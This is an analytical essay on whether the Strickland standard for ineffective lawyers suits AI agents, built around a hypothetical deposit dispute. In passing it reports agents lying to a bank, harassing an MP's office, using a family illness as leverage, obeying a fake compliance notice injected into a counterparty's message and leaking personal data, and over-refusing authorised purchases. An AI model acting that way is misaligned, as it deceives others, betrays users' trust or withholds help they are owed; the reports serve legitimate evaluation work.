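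In two of the cases West describes, the defence lawyer failed to get a DNA test, but the courts ruled differently. Josiah Sutton's family in Texas gave his lawyer at least $600 for an independent test, and the lawyer kept the money without ordering it. The court rejected Sutton's claim because he had not shown how testing might have established his innocence, and it suggested that the family complain to the state bar about the money. Anthony Hicks's lawyer in Wisconsin decided against a test because of the cost, but admitted that he had never asked what one would cost. He also said he had expected the judge to exclude the hair evidence, and that leaving it untested was a strategy. The court found none of this convincing and reversed the conviction, since the lawyer knew that the hairs would be a major issue and a test would have supported the defence he presented.

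West takes the different results as a sign of how inconsistently courts apply the test. Another possible explanation is that, by the time of Hicks's appeal, a DNA test had shown that one of the hairs was not his, whereas Sutton had no result to show the court. On this account, Sutton lost because he lacked the evidence that his lawyer had taken money to obtain, which is the difficulty Justice Marshall had predicted in *Strickland*.

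### The lawyer who slept

Calvin Burdine's case shows how hard prejudice can be to prove even when a lawyer's failure is obvious. Texas tried Burdine for murder in 1984 and sentenced him to death. Three jurors, the court clerk, and others later described his lawyer, Joe Cannon, as asleep or unresponsive during the trial. Egnor writes that Cannon denied this and said he closed his eyes and tilted his head to concentrate.

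In 1995 a Texas judge found that Burdine's lawyer, Cannon, had slept through a substantial part of the trial, and recommended relief. The state's highest criminal court accepted the finding but refused relief in a one-page, unsigned opinion, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas recounts in *Burdine v. Johnson* (1999). The Texas court concluded that Burdine had not proved that Cannon's sleeping affected the result. It is hard to see how anyone could have proved this, since nobody knows what Cannon would have objected to if he had been awake.

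The federal trial court ruled for Burdine, reasoning that having a sleeping lawyer is the same as having no lawyer. A divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that decision in 2000, but the full court restored it a year later. It presumed prejudice because Cannon had slept repeatedly while the prosecution was introducing evidence. Burdine then negotiated a life sentence with the possibility of parole.

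Egnor points out that if Cannon had stayed awake and made a few obvious objections, he might still have lost the trial, and Burdine would probably have had no grounds for a successful appeal.

The Fifth Circuit has since refused to extend *Burdine* to a defence team with one sleeping lawyer. In a Texas death penalty case, two jurors swore that the lead lawyer had dozed for long periods during the prosecution's evidence. According to law.co's *Alvarez v. Guerrero*, the majority held that the state courts could reasonably reject the claim because a second lawyer took an active part throughout. In August 2026, the prisoner asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing in his *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the state courts had applied *Strickland* unreasonably.

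### Deference to the lawyer and to the state court

The *Alvarez* judges asked whether the state courts had been reasonable, which is an easier test for a state to pass than whether they had been right. Under the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, once a state court has rejected a claim on its merits, a federal court can grant relief only if that decision contradicted or unreasonably applied settled Supreme Court law, or relied on an unreasonable view of the facts. Courts already presume that the lawyer was competent, so a federal court defers to both the lawyer and the state court.

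The U.S. Supreme Court's *Harrington v. Richter* (2011) shows how far this deference extends. A California jury convicted Joshua Richter of murder, and he complained that his lawyer had not used experts on blood evidence. The California Supreme Court rejected his claim without giving a reason. A federal appeals court granted relief, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that even an unexplained rejection deserves deference, and that relief is unavailable as long as fair-minded judges could disagree about whether the rejection was correct. According to Faegre Drinker's (2011) summary of the opinion, a competent lawyer could have chosen a strategy that did not need blood experts.

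A federal judge who reviews a court's unexplained refusal has to ask whether any reasonable analysis could have produced it, but if the court gave reasons, the judge reviews those reasons. Richardson (2026), in *Steen v. Dismukes*, acknowledges that this may appear to protect unexplained decisions more than explained ones, but concludes that the statute's wording requires it.

Richardson's opinion for a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel is also a good example of how a claim about missing records can fail. A North Carolina jury had convicted George Steen of sexual offences against a foster child. His defence was that the child often lied and had learned about sex elsewhere. Steen's lawyer never requested certain social services, counselling and medical records. The records indicated that the child had seen his father abuse his sister, that the sister had abused the child, and that a social worker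 had noted the child's frequent lies. A state appeals court assumed that the lawyer's work was deficient but rejected the claim because the jury had already heard similar evidence. The federal judges accepted that some fair-minded judges could find prejudice on these facts, but Steen lost because others could disagree.

The state and federal appeals courts both wrote reasoned opinions about an incomplete investigation, but neither decided whether a competent lawyer would have requested the records. The opinions therefore give other lawyers no guidance on how much to investigate.

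King found that federal judges also rejected nearly all the claims they considered without deferring to a state court, so the second layer of deference is not the only obstacle. Removing the 1996 rule would help prisoners like Steen, whose cases are close, but perhaps not many others.

### Rulings since 2024

The Supreme Court has recently overturned several lower-court decisions that favoured prisoners. *Thornell v. Jones* (2024) concerned an Arizona man, Danny Lee Jones, whose lawyer had not presented evidence of his brain damage, childhood abuse and psychiatric problems. A federal appeals court set aside his death sentence, but the justices reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Alito wrote that the appeals court had played down the seriousness of the crimes and overrated new evidence that differed little from what the sentencing judge had already heard. The Death Penalty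 Information Center reports that two of the dissenters agreed that the appeals court had weighed the evidence badly, but would have sent the case back to that court because they did not think the Supreme Court should reweigh a record thousands of pages long. Justice Jackson, the third dissenter, thought the appeals court was right.

Eleven days later the Court applied *Thornell* to a rather different case from Alabama. Marcus Williams had confessed to a rape and murder and to a later attempted rape. At sentencing his lawyer called two witnesses, one of whom the lawyer had met that day, and he had not spent the money available for an investigator. The jury never heard that a babysitter had repeatedly molested Williams when he was a small child. A federal trial judge held a hearing on the new evidence and ruled for Williams in a 141-page opinion, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court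 set aside the appeals court's judgment and told it to reconsider the case in light of *Thornell*, without explaining where it had gone wrong.

In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts must decide the claims that the parties bring. During Jeremiah Sweeney's murder trial in Maryland, a juror visited the crime scene and told the other jurors about it. The defence agreed to continue with the remaining eleven. Sweeney later argued that his lawyer should have asked to question them. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial because of a combination of failures by the juror, the judge and the lawyer, which Sweeney had not claimed. The justices reversed and sent the case back for a ruling on the lawyer alone. They added that Sweeney could win only if every fair-minded judge would agree that every reasonable lawyer would have acted differently.

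This approach makes a claim harder when several people contribute to a bad result. The Fourth Circuit thought that the juror, the judge and the lawyer had all made errors that together caused Sweeney's trial to go wrong, but a claim against the lawyer has to isolate the lawyer's share. Someone complaining about an AI agent could face the same difficulty if a vague instruction, a faulty website and a careless agent all contributed.

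In June 2026 the Court relied on *Sweeney* to vacate another Fourth Circuit decision, in *Walters v. Coleman* (2026). A Virginia court had ordered Christopher Coleman, a former soldier with combat injuries and post-traumatic stress disorder, to serve 28 years. The Fourth Circuit (2025) had ruled for him because his lawyer failed to investigate and present this history. The justices sent the case back in a one-paragraph order and did not endorse the lawyer's work. A month later the Fourth Circuit reversed a trial court that had granted relief to Langford, a South Carolina prisoner. According to the UNC School of Government's *Case Summaries* (2026), the trial court had in effect decided the matter afresh when it should have deferred to the state courts.

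Courts' disagreement about what counts as "the result" may matter more for other uses of the test. The Constitution forbids prosecutors to remove potential jurors because of their race. When a defence lawyer handles an objection to such removals badly, some courts ask only whether a competent objection would have succeeded. Mississippi's highest court also makes the client show that the trial would then have ended differently. Sotomayor (2026), in *Clark v. Mississippi*, calls that requirement "almost certainly wrong". To meet it, the client must argue that jurors of another race would have voted differently, which is the assumption the rule against discrimination forbids. She agreed with the Court's refusal to hear the case because the Mississippi court had also found the lawyer's work adequate. The lower courts still disagree, and which approach applies can decide a claim, because a client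 may be able to prove that one step would have gone better but have no evidence about the final result.

### What do successful claims have in common?

The best-known successful claims involve lawyers who failed to investigate. In *Wiggins v. Smith* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled for a Maryland prisoner whose lawyers had looked at a few records of his childhood and stopped, although money was available for a full social history. That history would have revealed severe physical and sexual abuse. In *Rompilla v. Beard* (2005), the lawyers had interviewed the family and consulted mental health experts, but had not read the public court file on an earlier conviction that they knew the prosecution would use. The file contained signs of mental illness and a terrible childhood. Both men won despite the 1996 statute. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), a lawyer hired a firearms expert he considered inadequate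 because he wrongly believed the law capped the fee at $1,000. The justices found the lawyer's work deficient and sent the question of prejudice back to the state courts. Alabama released Anthony Ray Hinton the next year, after almost three decades on death row.

Lower courts have upheld similar complaints. West reports that Ron Williamson's lawyer in Oklahoma did not investigate his client's mental competence or the last person seen with the victim, and never showed the jury a videotape of someone else confessing. Egnor cites a Florida lawyer who began looking for evidence against a death sentence less than two weeks before the trial, and a lawyer in a Ninth Circuit case who ignored clear proof that the prosecution's star witness was the real killer.

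In most of these cases the lawyer had a specific source to check, often at little expense, and knew or should have known that it mattered. The lawyers' explanations also did not hold up. Hicks's lawyer cited the cost of a test without ever finding out the price, and Hinton's lawyer relied on a limit that the state had already abolished. Courts had little to defer to because these cases did not involve a choice between two sensible strategies. *Rompilla* is the closest match to the unread lease in the deposit dispute, because those lawyers had worked hard on other parts of the case and the court still did not excuse their failure to read one document.

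The successful clients also had evidence to show a judge. Later lawyers had found records, witnesses or test results that could be compared with what the jury had heard. Finding such evidence takes time and money. Federal law guarantees a lawyer for the habeas petitions of prisoners facing execution, but most other prisoners have to manage without one. Even good evidence may not be enough. Marcus Williams had proof of childhood abuse, his trial lawyer had left an investigator's budget unspent, and two federal courts had ruled for him, but the Supreme Court set aside his win.

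## Do the reasons for deferring to lawyers apply to AI agents?

In *Strickland*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave reasons for presuming that a lawyer's work was competent and for making the client prove harm. Several of these reasons depend on facts about human lawyers or criminal trials that may not hold for an AI agent settling a dispute over a deposit.

The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, examined a similar set of reasons in *Hall v Simons* (2000). Until then, clients could not sue advocates for negligent work in court. According to Law Gazette's *Solicitor's Negligence*, the judges started from the rule that a wrong should have a remedy, which only a sound public reason could override, and found none of the traditional reasons strong enough. Law Gazette's *Law lords reject immunity for advocates* reports that all seven judges agreed to end the immunity in civil cases,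 but three would have kept it in criminal ones. So even judges who want to protect defence lawyers may see less need to protect lawyers in an ordinary dispute about money.

### Hindsight and the range of sound choices

People judge a decision more harshly once they know it turned out badly. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 article by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who found this bias in judges' assessments of negligence. A court reviewing a defence lawyer's work already knows that the client was convicted, so it defers to the lawyer to compensate for the bias.

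A reviewer could avoid the bias more directly with an AI agent. The log of the deposit dispute can show what the agent had read and been told when it accepted $400. The reviewer could read the log up to that moment, without learning what the lease said, and then judge whether accepting was reasonable. Human negotiators often leave no such record. *Settlement Malpractice*, a study of American clients' complaints about how their lawyers settled cases, found that clients and lawyers often disagreed about what the lawyer had said or done. Writing down advice takes a lawyer's time, which can be expensive in a small dispute, but software can log its steps for almost nothing.

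Logs are still imperfect, because the provider decides what they record and a model's written explanation of a choice may not describe what caused it. The log is therefore better evidence that the agent never opened the lease than of why it didn't. Yao proposes that developers keep tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals and the agent's use of other software, and that courts be able to hold missing records against whoever controlled the logging. A presumption in the provider's favour would reward it for keeping poor records, and where the records are good, hiding the outcome from whoever judges the agent's work deals with hindsight better.

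The variety of sound approaches is a better reason for deference, because negotiation allows at least as much variety as trial work. For example, experts disagree on whether a negotiator should make the first offer. Shopping agents also have to make judgement calls. Riedl and Desai describe one that has to buy groceries at the best price just after a bird flu outbreak, and must either pay far more than usual for eggs or not buy them.

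An agent's work is easier to repeat than a lawyer's. A court sees a lawyer defend a client once, but a tester could give the same agent the same deposit dispute a hundred times. Those runs would show whether the agent's failure to read the lease was a lapse (it read the lease in 95 runs) or a habit (it read the lease in only five). But the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since the original dispute, and the tester would have to simulate the landlord's replies. Repeated runs are good evidence of how an agent usually works, but weaker evidence of what the best move against this landlord would have been.

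*Settlement Malpractice* compares negotiation to jazz, in which there is no single right way to play but there are still wrong notes. It also separates a lawyer's moves against the other side from the lawyer's advice to the client. The moves deserve more deference because their success depends on how an opponent reacts, whereas no opponent reacts to private advice. An agent's preparation, such as reading the lease, is also private, since the landlord would not know about it. A reviewer could therefore defer to the agent's decision to settle quickly without excusing its failure to read the lease.

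A task can often be done well in many ways, which is a reason to accept different approaches, but this does not show that a particular agent was competent to choose among them. For lawyers, the Supreme Court relied on the legal profession to maintain standards high enough to justify presuming that they are competent. No profession trains or licenses AI agents. An agent that had passed a demanding independent test might deserve a similar presumption, at least for the kind of task tested.

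### Would strict rules spoil good work or drive help away?

The Supreme Court feared that detailed rules would interfere with a defence lawyer's independence, which the Constitution protects because the lawyer has to oppose the state. An AI agent has no comparable independence, because its provider shapes its behaviour through training and instructions and can change either. Users have more reason to worry about the provider's influence than about interference from rules. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 because the provider has a deal with the seller. A rule against this would make the agent more faithful to its user.

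Detailed rules could still make agents worse at their work. If a rule required an itemised list of repairs before every settlement, an agent might lose a good offer that expired that evening. Providers might also train agents to complete the required steps without using the information they gather. These are good objections to badly chosen rules, but skilled work can benefit from a short list of essential steps. Surgery requires a great deal of judgement, yet *Settlement Malpractice* cites experiments in which major surgical complications fell by 36% and deaths by 47% after hospitals introduced checklists.

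The Court also worried that close scrutiny would make lawyers timid and less willing to take appointed cases. Even for lawyers, there is little evidence of this. In *Wiley v. County of San Diego* (1998), the California Supreme Court reversed a lower court's decision that convicted clients need not prove their innocence before suing their lawyers, although the lower court had found no empirical evidence that the threat of such suits discourages lawyers from representing defendants.

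Liability can lead a company to withdraw a product, even though software does not become timid. Yao warns that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or lead developers to move to places with easier rules. People with small disputes and little money are the most likely to suffer. Suppose a provider charges $3 to handle a deposit dispute and takes on 100,000 of them a year. If 2% of users each won $400 in compensation, the provider would pay out $800,000 and collect $300,000 in fees. It would have to raise its price to at least $8 to cover the compensation, or stop offering the service. A lawyer would probably cost more than a $1,200 deposit, so some tenants would then have no help. A tenant who would have given up without the agent is better off with a careless $400 settlement than with nothing.

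This is a strong argument against requiring every agent to work as well as a good lawyer. It is weaker when the agent skipped a cheap step. Having a person check every settlement could make the service unaffordable, but an agent can read a lease for a few cents. The argument also depends on the assumption that the tenant would have recovered nothing without the agent. The tenant might have phoned the landlord and got $700, and would in any case have kept the right to claim the rest later. A binding settlement usually gives up that right, so bad help can leave someone worse off than no help. Concern for access therefore supports a low minimum standard, but it gives no reason to presume that an agent met it. Providers could also price and insure the risk of falling below that standard more easily if it were clear.

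### Floods of claims and the need for finality

Predictions that courts will be overwhelmed with claims have been wrong before. After *Hall v Simons*, many people expected a surge of suits against barristers, but Bennett's *Blasts from the past* reported that this had not happened.

AI agents could differ from lawyers because a single model may handle millions of transactions, and users could have other agents write their complaints. If users complained about one in a thousand of ten million settlements, there would be 10,000 complaints. But many would concern the same behaviour by the same model, so one careful investigation could establish whether the agent routinely accepted offers without reading the relevant documents. By contrast, a court that finds one defence lawyer careless learns almost nothing about other lawyers.

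A shared finding would not resolve every complaint, because leases and instructions differ and users may have had different versions of the agent. One tenant may have lost $800 while another, with an equally careless agent, lost nothing. Investigating the agent's conduct once would still save a lot of effort. It would also settle whether the agent's work was good enough, a question criminal courts often leave undecided about a lawyer's work.

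Finality matters in criminal law because a successful claim can force a second trial years later, when witnesses have died or forgotten what they saw. The tenant's claim against the provider would not disturb the settlement. The landlord would keep the $800, and the provider would pay if the tenant won. If the tenant tried to cancel the settlement, finality would matter a lot, because landlords could not rely on settlements made with AI agents if tenants could later undo them.

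*Should advocates' immunity continue?*, which defends the immunity that advocates still had in Australia when the article appeared, points out that compensation claims can also reopen old disputes. To decide what a client lost, a court has to work out how the original case should have ended, and it may contradict the original judge's decision. That would be a serious objection if an AI agent had argued the tenant's case in court and lost, but there was no judgment in the deposit dispute.

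### Who can prevent errors, and can anyone sort them?

One of the Supreme Court's two further reasons for making the client prove prejudice was that the government does not make a defence lawyer's errors and cannot prevent them, although it has to hold the new trial. A claim over an AI agent's errors, by contrast, would be against the provider, which can test the agent before release and correct a recurring error for every user afterwards. The threat of liability also matters more for the provider than for a human agent's employer, because nobody can penalise the software.

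A provider has limited control over its agent. A small company may build its agent on another company's model and be unable to retrain it. Correcting one habit can introduce another, and no test will reveal every failure. But the company can still decide what the agent must do before accepting an offer, and whether it may accept offers at all. The difficulty of preventing failures is a reason to excuse rare ones that sensible testing would have missed, but not an agent that regularly ignores a document in the user's folder.

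The Court's other reason was that lawyers' errors come in endless variety and are as likely to be harmless as harmful. It called representation "an art" and thought that an unprofessional step in one case might be brilliant in another. A provider whose agent handles thousands of similar disputes could measure the effect of a common error. It could run 5,000 test disputes in which the agent reads the lease and 5,000 in which it does not, then compare the amounts recovered. If skipping the lease lowered the average recovery by $250, nobody could still say that the error was as likely to be harmless as harmful.

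An average cannot show what happened to one tenant, though, and the results may not hold after a model update or in a city with different housing rules. Unusual errors may be too rare to measure. So this reason for deference is still fairly strong for one-off mistakes, but much weaker for repeated mistakes in routine work.

### Is a test for undoing convictions the right source?

The *Strickland* test decides whether the state may go on punishing someone whose lawyer performed badly. It is not designed to compensate clients or improve lawyers' work, the two things users would most want from a rule on AI agents. A prisoner who wins gets a new trial or sentencing hearing, but the tenant had no trial to repeat and mainly wants the missing money.

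Civil malpractice law is closer to this aim. The Sacramento County Public Law Library's *What is legal malpractice?* says that a lawyer must use the skill, prudence and diligence that lawyers commonly have, and is liable if failing to do so causes actual loss. It lists inadequate research as a common failure. The client does not have to overcome *Strickland*'s strong presumption of competence, so a similar rule for AI agents would make it easier for the tenant to show that failing to read the lease was poor work.

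Proving harm could be harder, however. In *Masellis v. Law Office of Leslie F. Jensen* (Justia), a California appeals court held that clients who say they settled for too little must prove their loss by the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, rather than to a "legal certainty", as the lawyer had argued. Even under the civil standard, a tenant with a 30% chance of a better settlement would recover nothing, though that chance might be enough under *Strickland*. *Settlement Malpractice* criticises such all-or-nothing results and proposes compensating clients for the value they lost, so a tenant who lost a 30% chance of another $500 would receive $150.

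Malpractice law has so far done little for clients with bad settlements. Of 16,741 reported malpractice cases in eleven states between 2008 and 2017, *Settlement Malpractice* found only 125 about settlements. Lawyers won 84 of these and clients won nine, while the others settled or had no clear outcome. The figures leave out claims that ended without a reported decision, but they suggest that removing the formal presumption is not enough. Courts often treat whatever a lawyer did in a negotiation as strategy, and clients struggle to prove that the other side would have paid more. In one exception, after BP decided to settle every claim from an explosion at a Texas refinery, the Texas Supreme Court allowed an expert to estimate one worker's loss from what similar workers had received. A provider with records of thousands of deposit disputes could supply the same kind of comparison.

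A client's consent can also protect a lawyer from being sued. In Pennsylvania, a client who agreed to a settlement cannot sue the lawyer over it without showing that fraud induced the agreement, though most states are less strict. A provider might similarly add a button asking the tenant to approve the $400, then argue that the loss was the tenant's own decision. A tenant who does not know what the lease says cannot judge well whether to approve, so approval should count for little unless the agent has first explained what the tenant would be giving up.

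The malpractice rules for criminal clients would be a particularly poor model. Most American jurisdictions require a convicted client to prove that they did not commit the crime, according to NWSidebar's *Alaska and Oregon Speak to 'Actual Innocence' Requirement for Malpractice Claims* (2026). Courts justify this on public policy grounds, mainly that people should not profit from their own crimes. That reason does not apply to a tenant asking for a deposit back, who would only have to show that some of the money was owed.

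Product liability law judges a product's design, which in the United States is generally defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. A court would ask whether the provider should have built the agent so that it could not accept a settlement before reading the lease. This test suits a product with millions of users, because the answer would apply to all of them. Yao would apply strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, when an agent abandons its user's goal. When the agent pursues the right goal by a poor method, as in the deposit dispute, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, who chooses how to do a job. The developer may then be liable for letting the agent make major commitments without confirmation, although a user who knowingly let it act without limits may share the blame.

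The tenant would face two difficulties with a product claim. First, American product liability mostly covers injuries and property damage, and usually leaves purely financial losses to contract law, where the provider's own terms may limit what it owes. Second, if the agent reads the lease in 99.5% of disputes, a court might well find nothing wrong with its design, and the tenants in the other 0.5% would lose. Those tenants would have a better chance under malpractice law, because the court would judge the work the agent did for each of them.

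## What should count as deficient work by an AI agent?

In *Strickland*, the Supreme Court could leave "reasonableness" loosely defined because judges could consult lawyers' professional norms. AI agents have no such norms, so someone must choose a comparator, the person or system to judge the deposit agent against, before deciding whether its work was deficient. That choice sets the performance floor, the lowest level of competence an agent must meet for a given kind of task. Agency law is a natural place to start because it already has a rule on how carefully human agents must work.

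### The duty of care in section 8.08

Under section 8.08 of the Restatement, an agent must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, which include any special skill or knowledge the agent has. An agent who claims a special skill must work as well as people who have it, even if the claim is false. The principal and the agent can change these duties by agreement.

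Suppose the tenant sends a friend to recover the deposit. A friend doing a favour only has to be as careful as a sensible friend would be. If she used to manage flats, she should use what she learned from that, and if she tells the tenant she is an expert in deposit disputes, she has to perform like one. The previous Restatement had a similar rule but, according to a textbook from Lumen Learning, it required an agent to meet the local standard for that kind of work and use any greater skill they had.

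*A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms* (Rhee, 2025) describes the duty of care as broadest in agency law and narrower in the law of unincorporated firms. Section 8.08 also contains nothing like *Strickland*'s strong presumption of competence. A minimum standard modelled on section 8.08 would therefore be stricter than one modelled on the criminal cases.

The provisions on skill could set quite a high minimum standard for AI agents. A language model has been trained on a great deal of housing law and can read a 20-page lease in seconds, so its failure to read one would be harder to excuse than almost any human's. Providers also advertise what their agents can do. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, acted in 2024 against a company called DoNotPay for exaggerating the abilities of its "AI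 lawyer". That case was about deceptive marketing, but by the logic of section 8.08, a company that sells an AI lawyer would also have to deliver work of a lawyer's standard.

But "agents in similar circumstances" could mean human agents or other AI agents, and the Restatement, which dates from 2006, does not settle which.

### Five possible comparators

The table shows how the deposit agent would fare under five comparators.

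| Comparator | Was the work deficient? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A competent human professional | Yes. A housing lawyer would read the lease before discussing figures. | Few people with small claims could afford that level of service from a human |
| An ordinary person acting alone | Unclear. Some tenants would check the lease, and others would take the $400 or give up. | The answer depends on which tenant one imagines |
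| The typical agent on the market | Only if most agents read the lease | Poor agents lower the standard for one another |
| The best available agent | Yes, if the best agent reads leases | An agent that read the lease and recovered slightly less than the best one would also be deficient |
| A written policy of reasonable steps | Yes, if the policy includes reading the lease | Someone has to write the policy and keep it up to date |

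Courts know how to apply the professional comparator, but the method is expensive. Under a jury instruction from the Illinois Courts, jurors in a professional negligence case must decide how a reasonably careful lawyer or doctor would have acted, using expert testimony and evidence of professional standards rather than their own knowledge. An expert's fee could easily exceed the $800 that the tenant gave up. Human professional standards also don't cover some of the ways that software fails and people do not. For example, professional guidance for lawyers includes little about obeying instructions hidden in an opponent's letter. In one of Liu's tests, the counterparty's message contained a fake compliance notice asking for a passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both.

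Comparing the agent with the user acting alone fits the argument about access to help, but it would give the most vulnerable users the lowest standard. People often delegate because they are busy, inexperienced or intimidated. The same work by the same agent could be competent for a student and deficient for a law professor.

A written policy that lists required steps avoids most of these problems, because the provider knows in advance what the agent must do and a reviewer can check the log against the list. The other comparators are still useful for deciding which steps to require. Professional practice suggests that the agent should have to read the lease, tests can show whether reading it affects the money recovered, and the best agents show which steps are technically possible. It is hard to justify leaving out a step that is useful and feasible and takes few resources.

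### Poor markets, new releases and basic services

Under the typical-agent comparator, skipping the lease would be acceptable if every agent on the market did it. This worry is realistic. In a joint evaluation of data leaks, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 realistic tasks, and none of the three was correct and safe in all of them. American negligence law has faced the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can fall behind what reasonable care requires.

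The same reasoning applies to AI agents if better work is feasible. *Loyal Agents* (Wang, 2026) found that general ability does not guarantee loyalty, defined as protecting the principal's information and resisting manipulation by the other side. Training aimed at these weaknesses reduced leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points per response in short exchanges, even in small models. So if most agents on the market leak information, that may reflect what providers chose to train for, and waiting for more capable models may not fix the problem.

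A standard based on other agents' performance also changes whenever those agents do. Suppose the minimum is the median agent's recovery in a set of test disputes, which rises from $700 in January to $850 in June. An agent that recovers $750 in both months would pass in January and fail in June, though its work had stayed the same. About half of all agents would also be deficient under this standard, however good they all became.

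Professional negligence law accounts for progress by judging work against the practices of its time. According to the American Institute of Architects' article *The standard of care*, an expert witness must know the profession's practices at the time of the service, under similar circumstances and in the same area. A settlement made in March should likewise be judged by the policy in force in March, even if a better model appeared in April. Whoever maintains the policy could revise it once a year to add steps that new models have made easy, such as checking recent local rulings on deposits. A provider still selling an old version would then have to make it meet the revised policy or withdraw it.

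A provider might sell a $3 deposit service as "basic" and argue that nobody should expect much at that price. Insurance law usefully distinguishes between advising customers and obtaining what they asked for. IRMI's *Independent agents pay special attention to your special relationship clients* explains that in most American states an ordinary insurance agent has no duty to advise customers on how much cover to buy. The agent must use reasonable skill to obtain the cover the customer requested, say promptly if it is unavailable, and avoid misleading anyone. A "special relationship" with the client can create further duties.

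A cheap AI agent could similarly offer a narrower service. It might write to the landlord, forward the reply and leave the decision to the tenant, so it would not need to assess the offer. But if a provider lets its agent negotiate and accept settlements, the agent should take the basic steps for that job whatever the price. A low price is a poor excuse for not reading the lease, since skipping it saves a few cents.

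Section 8.08 allows the parties to lower the standard by agreement, and providers write the agreements. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none expressly accepted duties such as loyalty or care. Higher paid tiers generally offered more access and capacity but did not change this. Companies that sell software to law firms, however, often accept a limited role as agent because the firms need them to do so to keep client communications confidential. Greenwood concludes that the consumer terms reflect a market choice that could change. Until those terms change, a performance floor that providers could waive in them would protect hardly anyone.

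### Which duties can be rules?

The Supreme Court refused to give lawyers a checklist, but Justice Marshall thought specific rules could cover much of their work. Fiduciary law combines general standards with specific rules. Sitkoff (2024) finds that every fiduciary relationship has general duties of loyalty and care, along with subsidiary rules that make them more specific. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) recommends the same structure for loyalty in AI systems. Developers would train a system to serve the user's best interests in general, and add firm constraints for problems that machine learning handles badly.

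An open standard is valuable because nobody can foresee every situation. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) argues that developers cannot specify the right action for an AI agent in every state of the world, and that a broad legal duty can guide the agent in situations its instructions don't cover. A checklist is more useful for a task that an agent performs thousands of times, since someone has to write it only once. A checklist also makes small claims practical, because the tenant could show from the log that the agent never opened the lease, without paying an expert to describe good negotiation.

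Four duties suit rules fairly well. One is to read the relevant documents. For a deposit dispute, the policy could name the lease, the move-in condition report and the landlord's list of deductions. An agent might open a file and ignore it, so the policy should also require the agent to record which lease clause governs deductions. If the tenant has lost the lease, the agent could request a copy from the landlord or warn the tenant that it is working without one.

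The duty to stay within authority is also easy to state as a rule when the user has set a limit. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent who spends $150 against a $100 limit may owe the principal the extra $50. But instructions are rarely this complete, and the law also gives an agent whatever authority the agent reasonably believes the task requires. That is why the assistant with no stated budget could probably choose the most expensive courier. Someone will still have to use judgement about limits the user didn't state.

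An agent should also ask before it binds the user, but asking about every commitment would defeat the purpose of delegating. Liu's tests use a compromise in which the principal sets two figures. The agent may accept anything at or above the higher figure, must refuse anything below the lower one, and must ask about offers in between. With figures of $900 and $500, the deposit agent would have had to refuse $400. The user should set the figures at the start, because a good offer may expire while the user is asleep.

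The requirement to report offers truthfully needs the fewest exceptions. The agent should report what the landlord offered and what the agent asked for in return, and never imply that it pressed for more when it did not.

Agents need latitude in deciding when to concede. After reading the lease, one competent agent might hold out for $1,000 while another takes $700 the same day to spare the tenant a month of waiting. Even $400 could be a sound settlement if the lease made the tenant pay for a ruined carpet. A reviewer should accept any of these choices if the agent took the basic steps and its reasons made sense given what it knew, much as *Strickland* protects a lawyer's informed strategy.

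An agent's latitude should not cover every tactic that might work. The AI testing company Vals AI asked six models to recover a £350 train fare after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* that Grok 4.7 contacted an MPs' office 50 times and Gemini lied to a bank. An assistant also told five companies about an illness in the family to put pressure on them. A policy that rewarded persistence alone would encourage these tactics. The competent response was to tell the user that the deadline had passed, and perhaps to send one polite request for an exception.

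Rules can also make agents too cautious. In Greenwood's tests, a model instructed to respect its user's limits sometimes declined purchases that the user had clearly authorised. A tenant whose agent refuses to negotiate has received no help, so the policy should treat an unjustified refusal as a failure too.

Writing a rule down also does not ensure that an agent follows it. When Liu added a checklist of fiduciary duties to one model's instructions, its success rate did not change significantly. A software guard that blocked unapproved commitments removed nearly all of that model's unauthorised agreements, although it could not stop the model from revealing secrets in its messages. The evidence is limited to a single model, but it suggests that providers should enforce rules in code where they can.

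### LoyaltyEval and the neglect of care

LoyaltyEval is an attempt to write such rules from legal sources. The researcher Inyoung Cheong published it in December 2025 through Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. According to Liu, Cheong drew up a handbook of loyalty rules from the Restatements and related sources, then tested whether a language model acting as a judge could spot violations in invented scenarios. A wider project by Consumer Reports and Stanford University has a similar plan. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's description, *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)*, a language model would use a handbook and specific scenarios to detect risky behaviour. Researchers would test it in simulated settings and design real-world ones.

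LoyaltyEval puts legal duties in a form that software can apply to many cases. But a judge that recognises a violation in a short scenario may miss one in the long, untidy log of a real negotiation. The deposit agent would probably pass LoyaltyEval, since it was careless but not disloyal. The Stanford project's handbook is meant to cover care as well as loyalty. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants to base both duties on business practice, which should make the rules realistic but could also lead them to accept bad practices that are common in a market where most agents perform poorly.

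Other projects have also concentrated on loyalty and authority. Greenwood's model contract includes a duty of care, but the seven fixed checks in the accompanying test cover matters such as hidden commissions, confirmation and disclosure, and none is specifically about care. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a register of providers that meet baseline privacy and security standards, and would forbid agents to benefit themselves at the user's expense. As Genasci Smith and colleagues describe it, the draft sets no minimum for the quality of an agent's work.

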